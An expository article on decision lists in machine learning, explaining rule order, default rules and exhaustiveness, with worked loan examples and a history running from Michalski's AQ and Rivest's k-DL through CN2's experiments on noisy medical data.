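# Decision lists as interpretable classifiers: rule order, default rules and completeness

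## How a decision list classifies, and what its default rule does

A decision list, also called a rule list or an ordered rule set, is a classifier made of if-then rules that apply in a fixed order. A classifier assigns a case, such as a loan application, to one of several classes, such as "grant" or "refuse". To classify a case, one checks the rules from the top and stops at the first one whose conditions hold, which determines the class. The last rule is a default rule, which has no conditions and so applies to every case that reaches it.

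Programs that learn if-then rules from examples date from the 1960s, and Ronald Rivest formally defined decision lists in 1987. Lists now compete with black-box models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, whose predictions nobody can trace by reading the model. Lists are appealing because a person can check their predictions by hand. How easy that is depends a good deal on the order of the rules and on the default at the end.

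### One hundred loan applicants

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants, each marked with the decision that would have been correct. A learning program has produced three rules and a default:

| Rule | Condition | Decision | Applicants captured | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | missed payment | refuse | 20 | 18 |
| R2 | high income | grant | 30 | 27 |
| R3 | under a year in the job | refuse | 10 | 7 |
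| Default | none | grant | 40 | 32 |

The list is right on 84 of the 100. An applicant who has missed a payment but has a high income meets the conditions of both R1 and R2. R1 comes first, so the answer is "refuse" regardless of income.

Every rule here has a single condition, but a rule may join several with "and". *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) includes a list that predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences. The default rule predicts "no" for everyone else.

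The column of captured applicants needs some care. A rule's coverage is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions, wherever the rule stands in the list. The inputs it captures are only those that meet its conditions and no earlier rule's. Angelino and colleagues write capture as a formula. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the conditions of the rules in order, then rule k captures an input exactly when

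¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬pₖ₋₁ ∧ pₖ

is true of that input, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

R1's coverage and capture are both 20 applicants, or 20%, because no rule comes before it. R2 captures 30 applicants, but its coverage could be anything from 30% to 50%, depending on how many of the 20 people with missed payments also have high incomes, which the table doesn't show. The default rule's empty condition holds for everybody, so its coverage is 100%, but it captures only 40 applicants.

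The rule share is the share of all inputs decided by a rule other than the default, here 60%. It is useful alongside accuracy because the overall figure of 84% combines two groups. The three learned rules are right on 52 of their 60 applicants, about 87%, and the default is right on 32 of its 40, or 80%. The default is still more accurate than R3, which is right on only 7 of its 10 applicants. *Forest-ORE* (2024) presents a method that extracts a small set of rules from a large ensemble of trees. It reports accuracy both on whole test sets and on the part that the rules cover, which averages 95% of the test set.

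### What happens without an order

A decision list without its order and default rule is a rule set, also called a decision set. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, describes two problems with rule sets. Rules that predict different classes may fire on the same input, and some inputs may match no rule. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call the first problem negative overlap. Marques-Silva (2022) also reports a conjecture that finding rule sets that avoid both problems is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which most theorists believe is harder than NP-hard.

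When two rules clash, the prediction can depend on how the clash is settled. Fürnkranz, Gamberger and Lavrač (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, describe 18 people by education, marital status, sex and whether they have children, and set a learner to predict whether each drives a mini, a sports car or a family car. Person 13 is a married man with a university degree and no children, who drives a mini. In their example rule set, one rule that covers him predicts a sports car and another predicts a mini. Adding up the training examples behind the two rules gives four sports cars against three minis, so the set wrongly predicts a sports car. Averaging the class proportions of the two rules gives 0.4 for the sports car and 0.6 for the mini, so the set correctly predicts a mini. A reader who sees only the rules cannot know which prediction to expect.

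The counts beside those rules add up to 16 for the class "mini", although only 12 people drive one, because the rules overlap and some people match more than one rule. In a decision list for the same data, the count beside each rule excludes everyone an earlier rule has captured, so nobody is counted twice.

A fixed order removes the need for voting, but it gives every rule after the first an unprinted condition, that no earlier rule applies. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, give the example of a list that predicts flight delays. Its first rule gives a 72% chance of delay in winter snow, and its second gives 35% for evening departures from a large hub. An evening flight that leaves a large hub in December snow fits both rules, and the list returns 72% because that rule comes first. The second rule therefore applies only to evening departures from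 a large hub that do not leave in winter snow. Because such exclusions are not printed, *Forest-ORE* concludes that the printed length of a rule in an ordered list understates its real length.

Rule sets can have the same problem. When rules overlap and conflict, many rule sets rank them by accuracy or a similar measure, which Yang and van Leeuwen argue implicitly reintroduces an order. In a decision list, readers can at least see which rules come first.

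### Two meanings of "complete"

Writers on rule learning use "complete" in different senses that are easy to confuse. One comes from concept learning, where the task is to describe a single class. Members of the class are positive examples and everything else is negative. Fürnkranz and colleagues call rules for the class complete if they cover every positive example, and consistent if they cover no negative one. Both conditions concern whether the rules classify examples correctly. The researchers add that both are unrealistic for data with errors, since rules that meet them will also fit the errors.

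The other use concerns whether a classifier always returns an answer. In teaching slides from the University of Pisa, rules are exhaustive if every possible combination of feature values meets the conditions of at least one rule. "Exhaustive" is the better word, and using it here reserves "complete" for concept learning.

The loan list is exhaustive, since it would give a decision on any applicant, including one unlike anybody in the records, but its rules for the class "refuse" are not complete. The counts in the table imply that 36 of the 100 applicants should have been refused: 18 correctly refused by R1, 7 correctly refused by R3, 3 wrongly approved by R2 and 8 wrongly approved by the default. The rules for "refuse" are incomplete because those last 8 meet the conditions of neither R1 nor R3. They are also inconsistent, because they turn away 5 applicants who deserved a loan.

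A decision list is exhaustive solely because of its default rule, whose empty condition holds for every input. This is true whatever the data and however good or bad the other rules are. Angelino and colleagues count a default with no rules above it as a valid list. A lender's list could consist only of "grant", which would be right for the 64 applicants who deserved a loan, or only of "refuse", which would be right for the other 36, and either list would be exhaustive.

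Rules that cover every training example still need a default. The four features in the car data allow 24 combinations, and the training data include only 18 of them. Fürnkranz and colleagues hold back the other six for testing. One of these is a single man with primary education and children, who drives a family car. None of the learned rules fires on him, so the default assigns him a mini, which is wrong. This is the only error in the six test cases, compared with one in the 18 training examples.

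### The reason behind a default decision

Siala and colleagues formally define the default as the rule with an empty set of conditions, which applies only when no other rule fires. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that, strictly speaking, the default is not a rule, because it has no explicit condition. They read it as having an implicit condition, that the conditions of all the other rules have failed. Both accounts apply the default to the same inputs, but the first describes it by its written conditions and the second by what must be true for it to apply.

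The implicit condition matters most to someone who wants a reason for the decision. An applicant who gets a loan under R2 can be told that it was granted because of a high income. The full reason also includes the absence of a missed payment, because R1 comes first, but the high income still supports the decision. For an applicant who gets a loan by default, the explanation consists only of the conditions that failed: no missed payment, no high income, and at least a year in the job. The lack of a high income is hardly a reason to lend anybody money. It is part of the explanation only because R2 would otherwise have decided the case.

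These failures are easy to list when each rule has one condition, but a rule that joins two conditions can fail in more than one way. In the reoffending list, the rule for men aged 18 to 20 fails for a woman of 19 and for a man of 40, and both may end up with the default's "no". Researchers only later studied how long such explanations become in larger lists.

The default rule takes its class, though not its condition, from the training data. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) follows a common practice and assigns it the majority class among the training records that no other rule covers. In the loan list, 32 of the 40 applicants who reach the default deserved a loan, so it grants one. The uncovered records may have much in common, or they may share nothing except that no other rule fitted them, and the default rule is written the same way in both cases.

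A default rule never fires if the other rules together cover every possible input. Siala and colleagues show that one can test for this with a single logical query, which determines whether any permissible input matches none of the other rules. The query can include known facts, such as that an unemployed person has no high salary, to exclude combinations that cannot occur.

### Lists and trees

A decision tree tests the input at each branching point and follows the branch that matches the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Every input follows exactly one path, so a tree has no overlaps to resolve and needs no default rule. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) describes the regions of a tree as forming a hierarchy and those of a list as arranged in a line.

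Angelino and colleagues point out that every rule list is a decision tree and that every tree has an equivalent list. As a tree, the loan list would start with the question about missed payments. "Yes" leads to a refusal and "no" leads to the question about income, and so on. The default becomes the last leaf, reached after three answers of "no". The path to this leaf states that all three conditions are false, which the list leaves implicit. The tree's rules may be longer, however, since, as Yang and van Leeuwen note, some conditions on a path may be there only to maintain the tree structure.

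### Why some users want a model they can read

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give troubleshooting as one of the main reasons for using interpretable models. They cite COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 input variables, and typing errors in these have affected its results. With a short list, a person can check the few facts that led to a decision. Rudin and colleagues argue that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and people may well decide not to. They also think readability is probably unnecessary where little is at stake, as in advertising, or where a person can easily verify the output.

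In lending, the law is another reason to be wary of a default rule that refuses people. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary on credit refusals, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, drawn from the factors it actually considered. If one negative factor triggers an automatic denial, the lender must name it. For a refusal under R1, that factor is the missed payment. A refusal by default would be harder to explain. Under Regulation B, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, "internal standards or policies" are not a sufficient reason, and "none of our rules for granting a loan applied to you" sounds much like that. The lender would have to go back through the rules that did not apply and find the facts that mattered.

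European law requires something slightly different. The press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. Giving them the algorithm is not enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may help. Even a list of three rules takes some thought to explain this way. For example, an applicant might have a missed payment, an ordinary income and six months in the job. R1 refuses the loan because of the missed payment. Without the missed payment, R1 would not apply, but the application would still fail to meet R2, and R3 would refuse it.

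## 1969 to 1987: From rule covers to a theory of decision lists

Michalski's *On the Quasi-Minimal Solution of the General Covering Problem* (1969) introduced AQ, the method behind a long line of rule-learning programs. AQ looks for complete and consistent rules for one class that also do well on another measure, such as having few rules. The paper appeared in a conference volume on switching circuits, a field in which engineers look for the shortest logical expression that does a given job.

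### AQ: covering one class at a time

Michalski (2004), in *Generating Alternative Hypotheses in AQ Learning*, restates the simplest version of the method:

1. Pick at random a positive example that no rule covers yet. This is the seed.
2. Build the seed's "star", the set of all rules that cover the seed, cover no negative example and are as general as possible.
3. Keep the best rule in the star, by a criterion that the user chooses.
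4. Set aside the positive examples that this rule covers. If any are left, go back to step 1.

The rules kept in step 3 form the "cover" of the class. Separate-and-conquer is the strategy of learning a rule, setting aside the examples it covers and repeating on the rest.

Most of the work is in step 2. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) reconstructs this step in AQR, a plain version of AQ. The star begins as a single rule with no conditions, which covers everything. As long as some rule in the star covers a negative example, AQR picks one such example and lists every test that the seed passes and the negative example fails. It then replaces the star with all the rules it can form by adding one of these tests to one of its rules. It drops any rule that is a narrower version of another and, if more than a preset number remain, discards the worst.

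The car data from the previous section give a small example. Two of the 18 people in the training data drive a family car. Both are married men with children, one with primary and one with secondary education. Suppose the man with primary education is the seed, and that every test has the form "attribute = value". One sports car driver differs from him only in having no children, so every rule in the star must require children. One mini driver differs from him only in being a woman, so every rule must also require a man. "Men with children" still covers two mini drivers, both single, one with secondary education and one with a degree. Requiring either marriage or primary education excludes both of them, which leaves two rules in the star:

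- married men with children
- men with children and primary education

AQR selects the rule that covers more positive examples. The first rule covers both family car drivers and the second covers only one, so AQR keeps the first, which completes the cover. The second rule would have correctly classified the single man with primary education and children whom the default rule misclassified in the test data. But it would have missed another family car driver in the test data, a married man with a degree and children. The training data does not show that both rules are needed.

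The cover is complete and consistent on the training data, which is what AQ aims for. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, note that many covers usually satisfy both conditions, so the user has to supply a further criterion. This aim becomes doubtful when the data contain errors. Michalski and Kaufman, in *Learning Patterns in Noisy Data*, later measured completeness and consistency as percentages and traded one against the other. The next section describes how other learners dealt with errors.

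### Inputs that match several rules, or none

With more than two classes, AQ treats each class in turn as the positive one and all the others as negative. The resulting rule set has both problems described earlier, although the covers don't conflict on the training examples.

If several rules match an example, AQR predicts the most common class among the training examples that those rules cover. If none match, it predicts the most common class in the whole training set. So AQR has a default class, although its rules have no order.

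When several rules match an example, AQ15 scores each rule by the share of all training examples it covers. It combines two scores for the same class, a and b, into a + b − ab. If one matching rule for class A covers 20% of the training examples, and two matching rules for class B cover 12% and 10%, then A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.012 = 0.208, so AQ15 chooses B.

When no rule matches, AQ15 chooses the class that fits best. Each condition in a rule scores 1 if it holds and otherwise scores the fraction of the attribute's possible values that it accepts. The rule's fit is the product of these scores and the share of training examples it covers. Suppose a rule refuses loans to applicants who have missed a payment and spent under a year in their job, and it covers 20 of 100 past applicants. An applicant who has missed a payment but been in their job longer fails the second condition,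 which accepts one of two possible values, so the rule's fit is 1 × ½ × 0.20 = 0.10. AQ15 compares this with the fit of the rules for "grant".

This scheme can assign different unmatched inputs to different classes, which a default rule cannot do. Michalski and colleagues found that it could make up for many missing rules. On records of 148 lymphography patients with four possible diagnoses, they kept only the rule with the largest coverage for each class. The number of rules fell from 12 to 4, while accuracy on test patients went from 81% to 82%. The scheme did less well at locating primary tumours among 22 possible sites, where going from 104 rules to 20 reduced accuracy from 39% to 29%. The drawback is that checking a prediction for an unmatched input requires doing the arithmetic for every class.

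Later versions of AQ let the user choose how covers relate to each other. Michalski and Kaufman (2001), in *The AQ19 System for Machine Learning and Pattern Discovery*, describe three modes. In the first, covers may overlap where there are no training examples, and an input in the overlap gets the answer "A or B". The second forbids overlaps, but the rules may then depend on which class the program learns first. The third, also called "decision list mode", puts the classes in order.

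### Rivest's definition

A cover for a single class is close to a decision list. In concept learning, as Fürnkranz and colleagues note, any example that no rule covers counts as negative, so the cover has an implicit default. In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) made the default part of the definition of a decision list and allowed the rules above it to predict either class.

Rivest describes each input by n variables, x₁ to xₙ, which are either true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₂ or ¬x₂. A term is a set of literals joined by "and". A decision list is a sequence of pairs

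(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

where each f is a term, each v is 0 or 1, and the last term fᵣ is the constant "true", which has no literals. The list's value for an input is vⱼ, where j is the smallest number for which fⱼ is true of that input. The last term guarantees that there is such a j.

Rivest's paper includes this short example:

(x₁, 0), (x₂, 1), (x₃, 1), (true, 0)

Suppose x₁ stands for a missed payment, x₂ for a high income, x₃ for owning a home, and 1 for granting a loan. Three variables allow eight possible inputs, which the list divides up as follows:

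| Item | Inputs that meet its term | Inputs it captures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (x₂, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (x₃, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (true, 0) | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Rivest suggests reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early and the more general patterns come later. Here the general pattern is to refuse. Home owners and people with high incomes are exceptions. People with missed payments are exceptions to those exceptions, so their item has to come first.

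### What short rules can express in order

Rivest writes k-DL for the set of all functions that a decision list can express when no term has more than k literals. The loan example is in 1-DL. The limit applies to the length of each rule and not to the number of rules. Rivest compares k-DL with three older ways of writing a function under the same limit:

- **k-DNF**: terms of at most k literals, joined by "or".
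- **k-CNF**: clauses joined by "and", where each clause is at most k literals joined by "or".
- **Depth-k trees**: decision trees that ask at most k questions about any input.

k-DL includes every function that can be written as a k-DNF formula, a k-CNF formula or a decision tree of depth at most k. Giving each term of a k-DNF formula the value 1 and adding the default (true, 0) at the end turns the formula into a decision list. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a list's values negates its function, so k-CNF formulas also have lists, because each is the negation of a k-DNF formula. In a tree, each path that ends in a leaf marked 1 can be written as a term, and together these terms form a k-DNF formula, which can be turned into a list in the same way.

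The loan example shows that k-DL also contains functions that none of the three can express. With k = 1, a DNF formula joins single literals with "or", so at least one literal would have to guarantee a loan by itself. None does, because a missed payment overrides both income and home, and having no missed payment is not enough alone. A CNF formula with k = 1 joins single literals with "and", so every literal would have to be necessary for a loan. Only having no missed payment is necessary, and it isn't sufficient.

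A tree for this function needs depth three, although every rule in the list has one condition. In a tree of depth two, each leaf would receive an even number of the eight inputs, so the number of inputs with value 1 would be even, but the list gives the value 1 to three inputs. Every list is also a tree, as the previous section noted, but the tree's depth may have to be much greater than the number of conditions in the list's longest rule.

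For larger k, Rivest's proof contained a mistake about prime implicants, which are terms that guarantee the value 1 but stop doing so if any literal is dropped. Rivest claimed that a function with a prime implicant of t literals has no DNF formula made of shorter terms. Kohavi and Benson (1993) showed in *Research Note on Decision Lists* that this is false. For example, the function (w ∧ x ∧ a) ∨ (y ∧ z ∧ ¬a) has the prime implicant w ∧ x ∧ y ∧ z, because that term guarantees the value 1 whatever a is and needs all four of its literals. Yet the terms in the formula have only three literals each.

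Kohavi and Benson repaired the proof by counting only essential prime implicants, each of which covers some input that no other prime implicant covers. They also proved that, for any n above 2, a list with at most two literals per term can represent a function that needs terms of n literals in DNF and clauses of n literals in CNF, which is a stronger result. Their function returns the value of x₁, except when all the other variables are 1, when it returns the opposite. When x₁ is 0 and every other variable is 1, the function returns 1, but changing any single variable makes it return 0. A DNF term that covers this input must therefore mention all n variables, since a shorter one would also cover an input with value 0. A decision list avoids the long term by first handling inputs where some other variable is 0, using pairs such as (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, 1) and (¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, 0). The pairs (¬x₁, 1) and (true,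 0) then classify the two remaining inputs.

### A greedy algorithm that cannot get stuck

Rivest's learning algorithm takes a sample of examples and a limit k:

1. If the sample is empty, stop.
2. Go through the terms of at most k literals until one turns up for which all the examples that meet it have the same class. If there is none, report that no list in k-DL fits the sample.
3. Add this term to the end of the list, with that class as its value.
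4. Remove the examples that meet the term, and return to step 1.

A term that no remaining example satisfies is useless and can be skipped. Once all the remaining examples have the same class, the term "true" qualifies and becomes the default.

On the eight inputs of the loan example with k = 1, (x₁, 0) has to come first because x₁ is the only variable or negated variable whose matching inputs all have the same class. x₂ does not qualify at first because two of the people with high incomes have missed payments. Once (x₁, 0) removes those two, (x₂, 1) is allowed. AQ never removes negative examples while it covers a class, so it would need the longer rule ¬x₁ ∧ x₂.

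No choice this greedy algorithm makes can prevent it from finding a consistent list later, although early choices often cause other greedy methods to fail. Suppose some list L in k-DL fits the whole sample. L then also fits whatever examples remain after the algorithm has removed some. Take the first term in L that at least one remaining example satisfies. No remaining example satisfies an earlier term, so L gives every remaining example that satisfies this term the class paired with it. Since L fits these examples, they must all have that class, and the algorithm can use the term. This holds at every stage, so the algorithm finds a consistent list whenever one exists.

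An early choice can still make the list longer than necessary. The function "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄" has a list of three items:

(x₁ ∧ x₂, 1), (x₃ ∧ x₄, 1), (true, 0)

Rivest suggests choosing the term that accounts for the most examples at each step, as a way to get shorter lists. If the sample contains all 16 possible inputs and the algorithm starts with x₁ ∧ x₂, the best next term by this standard is ¬x₃ or ¬x₄, which would each remove six inputs, while x₃ ∧ x₄ would remove only three. Taking ¬x₃ leads to a list of four items:

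(x₁ ∧ x₂, 1), (¬x₃, 0), (x₄, 1), (true, 0)

Rivest notes that finding the shortest list that fits a sample is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Researchers only later built programs that use exact search to find short lists on datasets of useful size.

### How many examples are enough

A list that fits its training examples may still do badly on new ones. Without a limit on the length of terms, a list could have a separate rule for every example, and Rivest dismisses such lists as uninteresting because they are as long as the data. The limit k makes possible the kind of guarantee that Leslie Valiant defined in 1984. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a function that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs, using a number of examples and a running time that grow only polynomially.

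The argument, which Rivest takes from Blumer and colleagues, starts with one bad function, wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. It agrees with a random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the class contains |F| functions, the probability that any bad one agrees with the whole sample is at most |F|(1 − ε)ᵐ. Since (1 − ε)ᵐ is at most e^(−εm), this is no more than δ once

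m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, any function in the class that fits them all is probably good enough, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm finds.

The remaining step is to bound the number of functions in k-DL. Let C be the number of terms with at most k literals. Each term can be absent from the list, present with value 0 or present with value 1, and the terms can come in any order, so k-DL contains at most 3^C × C! functions. C grows no faster than nᵏ, so for fixed k the logarithm of this bound grows at most polynomially in n. The algorithm is also fast because it checks at most C terms in each round.

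With 20 variables and k = 1, the empty term and 40 literals make 41 terms. The formula then requires about 1,620 examples, out of more than a million possible inputs, for an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. With k = 2 there are 801 terms, and the number of examples rises to about 54,000. These are worst-case figures, and a learner may well need fewer examples, but they show how quickly the number grows with rule length. *On PAC learning algorithms for rich Boolean function classes* (Hellerstein and Servedio, 2007) gives a running time of n^O(r) for lists with terms of up to r literals.

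They also report Avrim Blum's result that every tree with s leaves is equivalent to a list whose terms have at most log₂ s literals. This holds because at least one leaf in such a tree can be reached by answering at most log₂ s questions. To build the list, one writes the path to that leaf as the first rule, removes the leaf, and repeats with the smaller tree. A tree with 16 leaves becomes a list with at most four conditions per rule, even if some paths in the tree are 15 questions long.

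Rivest points out that a richer class can be easier to learn, because the learner has more acceptable answers to choose from. For example, unless P = NP, DNF formulas with at most k terms are not learnable in Valiant's sense for k of 2 or more if the answer must have the same form. But all of these formulas can be rewritten in k-CNF, which is learnable.

The guarantee holds only if some list in k-DL classifies every input correctly, k is fixed in advance, new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, and the data contain no errors. If two applicants have identical records but different correct decisions, no list fits both, and the algorithm reports failure. It would never choose R1 from the previous section's loan list, because 2 of the 20 applicants whom R1 refuses deserved a loan. Rivest left open how to handle errors in the class labels and examples with missing values.

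### How many rules a default saves

The function "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄" also shows how much work a default can do. Lindgren and Boström, in *Resolving Rule Conflicts with Double Induction*, write it out in three ways. The smallest decision tree has seven leaves and so gives seven rules. A decision list needs two rules and a default. A rule set without a default needs six rules, two for class 1 and these four for class 0:

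- x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0
- x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 0
- x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0
- x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 0

An input belongs to class 0 when each of the two pairs contains a 0. Either variable in a pair can be the 0, so class 0 needs 2 × 2 = 4 rules. With n separate pairs, class 1 needs n rules and class 0 needs 2ⁿ. Fewer rules can't cover class 0, because each of the 2ⁿ inputs with exactly one 0 in every pair needs its own rule. A class 0 rule that covers one of these inputs has to include the 0 from every pair, since otherwise it would also cover an input where both variables of a pair are 1. It therefore can't cover any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 inputs.

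| Pairs | Decision list | Rule set without a default |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 rules and a default | 6 rules |
| 5 | 5 rules and a default | 37 rules |
| 10 | 10 rules and a default | 1,034 rules |

The rules for class 0 are also longer, each with one condition per pair. For ten pairs, the list contains 20 conditions in total and the rule set contains 10,260.

The default can save this many rules even when it decides few inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, each pair fails with probability ¾, so with two pairs the default decides 9 of the 16 inputs. With ten pairs it decides under 6% of inputs but still replaces 1,024 rules.

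The saving also depends on which class the default predicts. A list that defaults to class 1 and has rules only for class 0 needs all 2ⁿ of them. AQ needs them too when it learns a separate cover for each class, because one cover has to describe every way the pairs can fail.

Lindgren and Boström also note that default decisions are hard to explain. The longer rule set can explain a prediction of class 0 with a single rule, such as "x₁ and x₃ are both 0".

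## 1989 to 1991: Learning ordered and unordered rules from noisy data

Rivest's algorithm and AQ both look for rules that make no mistakes on the training examples, so one wrong entry can exclude a good rule or force extra conditions onto it. CN2, which Clark and Niblett published in 1989, learns decision lists whose rules may be wrong about some of the training examples. It combines AQ's search with an idea from ID3, a program that learns decision trees. ID3 considers every test at each branching point, and its successors stop a branch when further tests would probably fit only chance patterns.

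### How CN2 builds a list

An outer loop builds the list one rule at a time:

1. Search the remaining examples for the best set of conditions that passes a significance test.
2. If there is one, add it to the end of the list as a rule that predicts the most common class among the examples it covers.
3. Remove all the examples that the rule covers, including those it gets wrong, and go back to step 1.
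4. When the search finds nothing, or no examples are left, add a default rule that predicts the most common class in the training data.

Step 1 uses a beam search that goes from general to specific. It starts with a rule that has no conditions, and so covers every example, then forms every possible rule with one condition. It keeps the best few of these, extends each by every possible further condition, keeps the best few again, and so on, while recording the best significant rule so far. The number of rules kept at each stage is the beam width, which was 15 in the 1989 tests. With a width of one, CN2 behaves like ID3 growing a single branch. A wider beam can find a rule whose first condition looks unpromising by itself.

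AQ also uses a beam search, but CN2 has no seed and so considers more candidates at each step. CN2 was still much faster, because it can stop before its rules are perfect. On the lymphography records, CN2 took 15 minutes and AQR, the plain version of AQ, took 170.

CN2 scores candidates by entropy, which measures how mixed the classes are among the examples a rule covers:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

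Here pᵢ is the share of covered examples that belong to class i. Entropy is 0 if all the examples belong to one class and 1 if they are evenly split between two, so lower is better. In the loan list, R1 captures 18 applicants who should be refused and 2 who should not, so its entropy is 0.47. R3 captures 7 and 3, so its entropy is 0.88.

Clark and Niblett preferred entropy to the percentage of correct predictions because entropy gives better scores to rules that are easy to improve. Suppose two rules are each right on 70% of the examples they cover. The first rule's errors are spread evenly over three other classes, while the second's all belong to one. Their entropies are 1.36 and 0.88, so CN2 ranks the second higher, because excluding a single class would remove all its errors.

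Entropy takes no account of how many examples a rule covers. A rule that covers one applicant scores a perfect 0, so CN2 also tests whether a rule's results could easily be due to chance. It compares the number of covered examples in each class, fᵢ, with the number eᵢ that one would expect if the rule had picked the same number of training examples at random:

2 × Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/eᵢ)

This likelihood-ratio statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of classes minus one. With two classes, a rule needs a score of 3.84 to pass at the 95% level and 6.63 at the 99% level.

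Of the 100 loan applicants, 36 should have been refused. R1 covers 20 applicants, including 18 who should have been refused, while 20 picked at random would include 7.2 on average. R1 therefore scores 25.6. R3 covers ten applicants, including seven who should have been refused, compared with 3.6 expected by chance. It scores only 4.8, which passes the significance test at the 95% level but fails at 99%. If CN2 found no better rule at the stricter level, it would stop after R2, and R3's ten applicants would get loans by default. The list would then be right on 80 of the 100 past applicants instead of 84. Whether it would do worse on new applicants depends on whether R3 reflects a real pattern.

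CN2 sets the default to the most common class in the whole training set, not just among the examples that no rule covers. The two classes are usually the same, but they can differ. Suppose 64 of 100 applicants deserve loans, and the rules grant loans to 60 of them and cover nobody else. The default would then grant loans to all 40 remaining applicants, although 36 of them should be refused. The current source code of Orange, a data-analysis program that includes both versions of CN2, chooses the default in the same way.

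### Does the list beat its own default?

Clark and Niblett tested CN2 on three sets of patient records from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. Two were the lymphography and primary tumour data that Michalski and colleagues had used for AQ15. The third describes 286 patients after breast cancer surgery, and the task is to predict whether the cancer will return within five years. Clark and Niblett randomly split each dataset five times, using 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results.

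For comparison, they ran AQR, ASSISTANT (a descendant of ID3) and a simple Bayesian classifier, which combines the evidence from all the attributes as if they were independent. They also tested a default rule on its own. The table gives accuracy on the test patients, with model size in brackets. Size is the number of nodes in a tree or conditions in a rule set, and the default rule counts as one.

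| Method | Lymphography | Breast cancer | Primary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule alone | 56% (1) | 71% (1) | 26% (1) |
| Tree, unpruned | 79% (41) | 62% (112) | 40% (178) |
| Tree, pruned | 78% (36) | 68% (44) | 42% (52) |
| Bayesian classifier | 83% | 65% | 39% |
| AQR | 76% (76) | 72% (208) | 35% (562) |
| CN2, 99% threshold | 82% (12) | 71% (4) | 36% (19) |

CN2 learned by far the smallest models. It was about as accurate as the other methods on lymphography, but the pruned tree was more accurate on primary tumours. AQR's rules fitted the lymphography and breast cancer training data perfectly, but their accuracy fell by 24 and 28 percentage points, respectively, on new patients. CN2's accuracy fell by 9 points on lymphography and only 1 on breast cancer.

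In the breast cancer data, 201 of the 286 patients had no recurrence. The default rule, which predicts "no recurrence" for everyone, was right on 71% of the test patients, a higher accuracy than the pruned tree, the unpruned tree or the Bayesian classifier. CN2 also scored 71%, but only because it added almost nothing to the default. Without the default as a baseline, an accuracy of 68% might have looked like a modest success.

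Clark and Niblett concluded that there were virtually no significant correlations between the attributes and recurrence. This would be surprising, since the nine attributes listed by the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets, include tumour size and degree of malignancy. Accuracy can miss such correlations. If large tumours raised the risk of recurrence from 30% to 45%, "no recurrence" would still be the best prediction for those patients, and a classifier that took tumour size into account would score no higher than the default. The gaps between the methods are also small. Each test set had about 86 patients, so a difference of three percentage points amounts to two or three people. The default's 71% accuracy is of no use to a doctor, since it misses every patient whose cancer returns.

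It may seem odd that a classifier can learn from data and end up worse than one that ignores every attribute. Clark and Boswell, in *Rule Induction with CN2* (1991), explain this with an extreme case. Suppose 70% of examples belong to one class and 30% to another, and the attributes have nothing to do with the class. A learner that overfits completely makes a separate rule for every training example. About 70% of its rules predict the first class and are right 70% of the time, and the other 30% predict the second class and are right 30% of the time. Its accuracy is

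0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

while the default rule is right 70% of the time. If the larger class has a share p, the comparison is between p² + (1 − p)² and p, and the default wins whenever p is between one half and one. The unpruned tree's 62% on breast cancer falls between the two figures.

### What noise does to the rules and to the default

Clark and Niblett also made artificial data in which they could control the noise. Each dataset had 200 examples, half of them for training, and 12 attributes. A single rule defined one class, and everything else belonged to the other. They then replaced a share of the training values, including class labels, with random ones, and left the test examples clean. When each attribute had eight possible values, the results included these:

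| Values randomised | Accuracy of the whole list | Accuracy of the rules without the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 98% |
| 10% | 80% | 98% |
| 20% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 63% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | 58% |

The whole list's accuracy fell 30 points between no noise and 60% noise, but the accuracy of the rules above the default fell only 8. Clark and Niblett describe the result as a list of accurate rules with a default that is right about half the time. If the default was right half the time, the rules above it classified about 90% of the examples without noise, 63% at 10% noise and 33% at 60% noise. CN2 mostly responded to noise by finding fewer rules and leaving more examples to the default. This suits an expert who wants reliable rules to study, but it makes CN2 a weaker classifier. The pruned tree scored 93% at 10% noise, 13 points more than CN2, though it was about twice as large.

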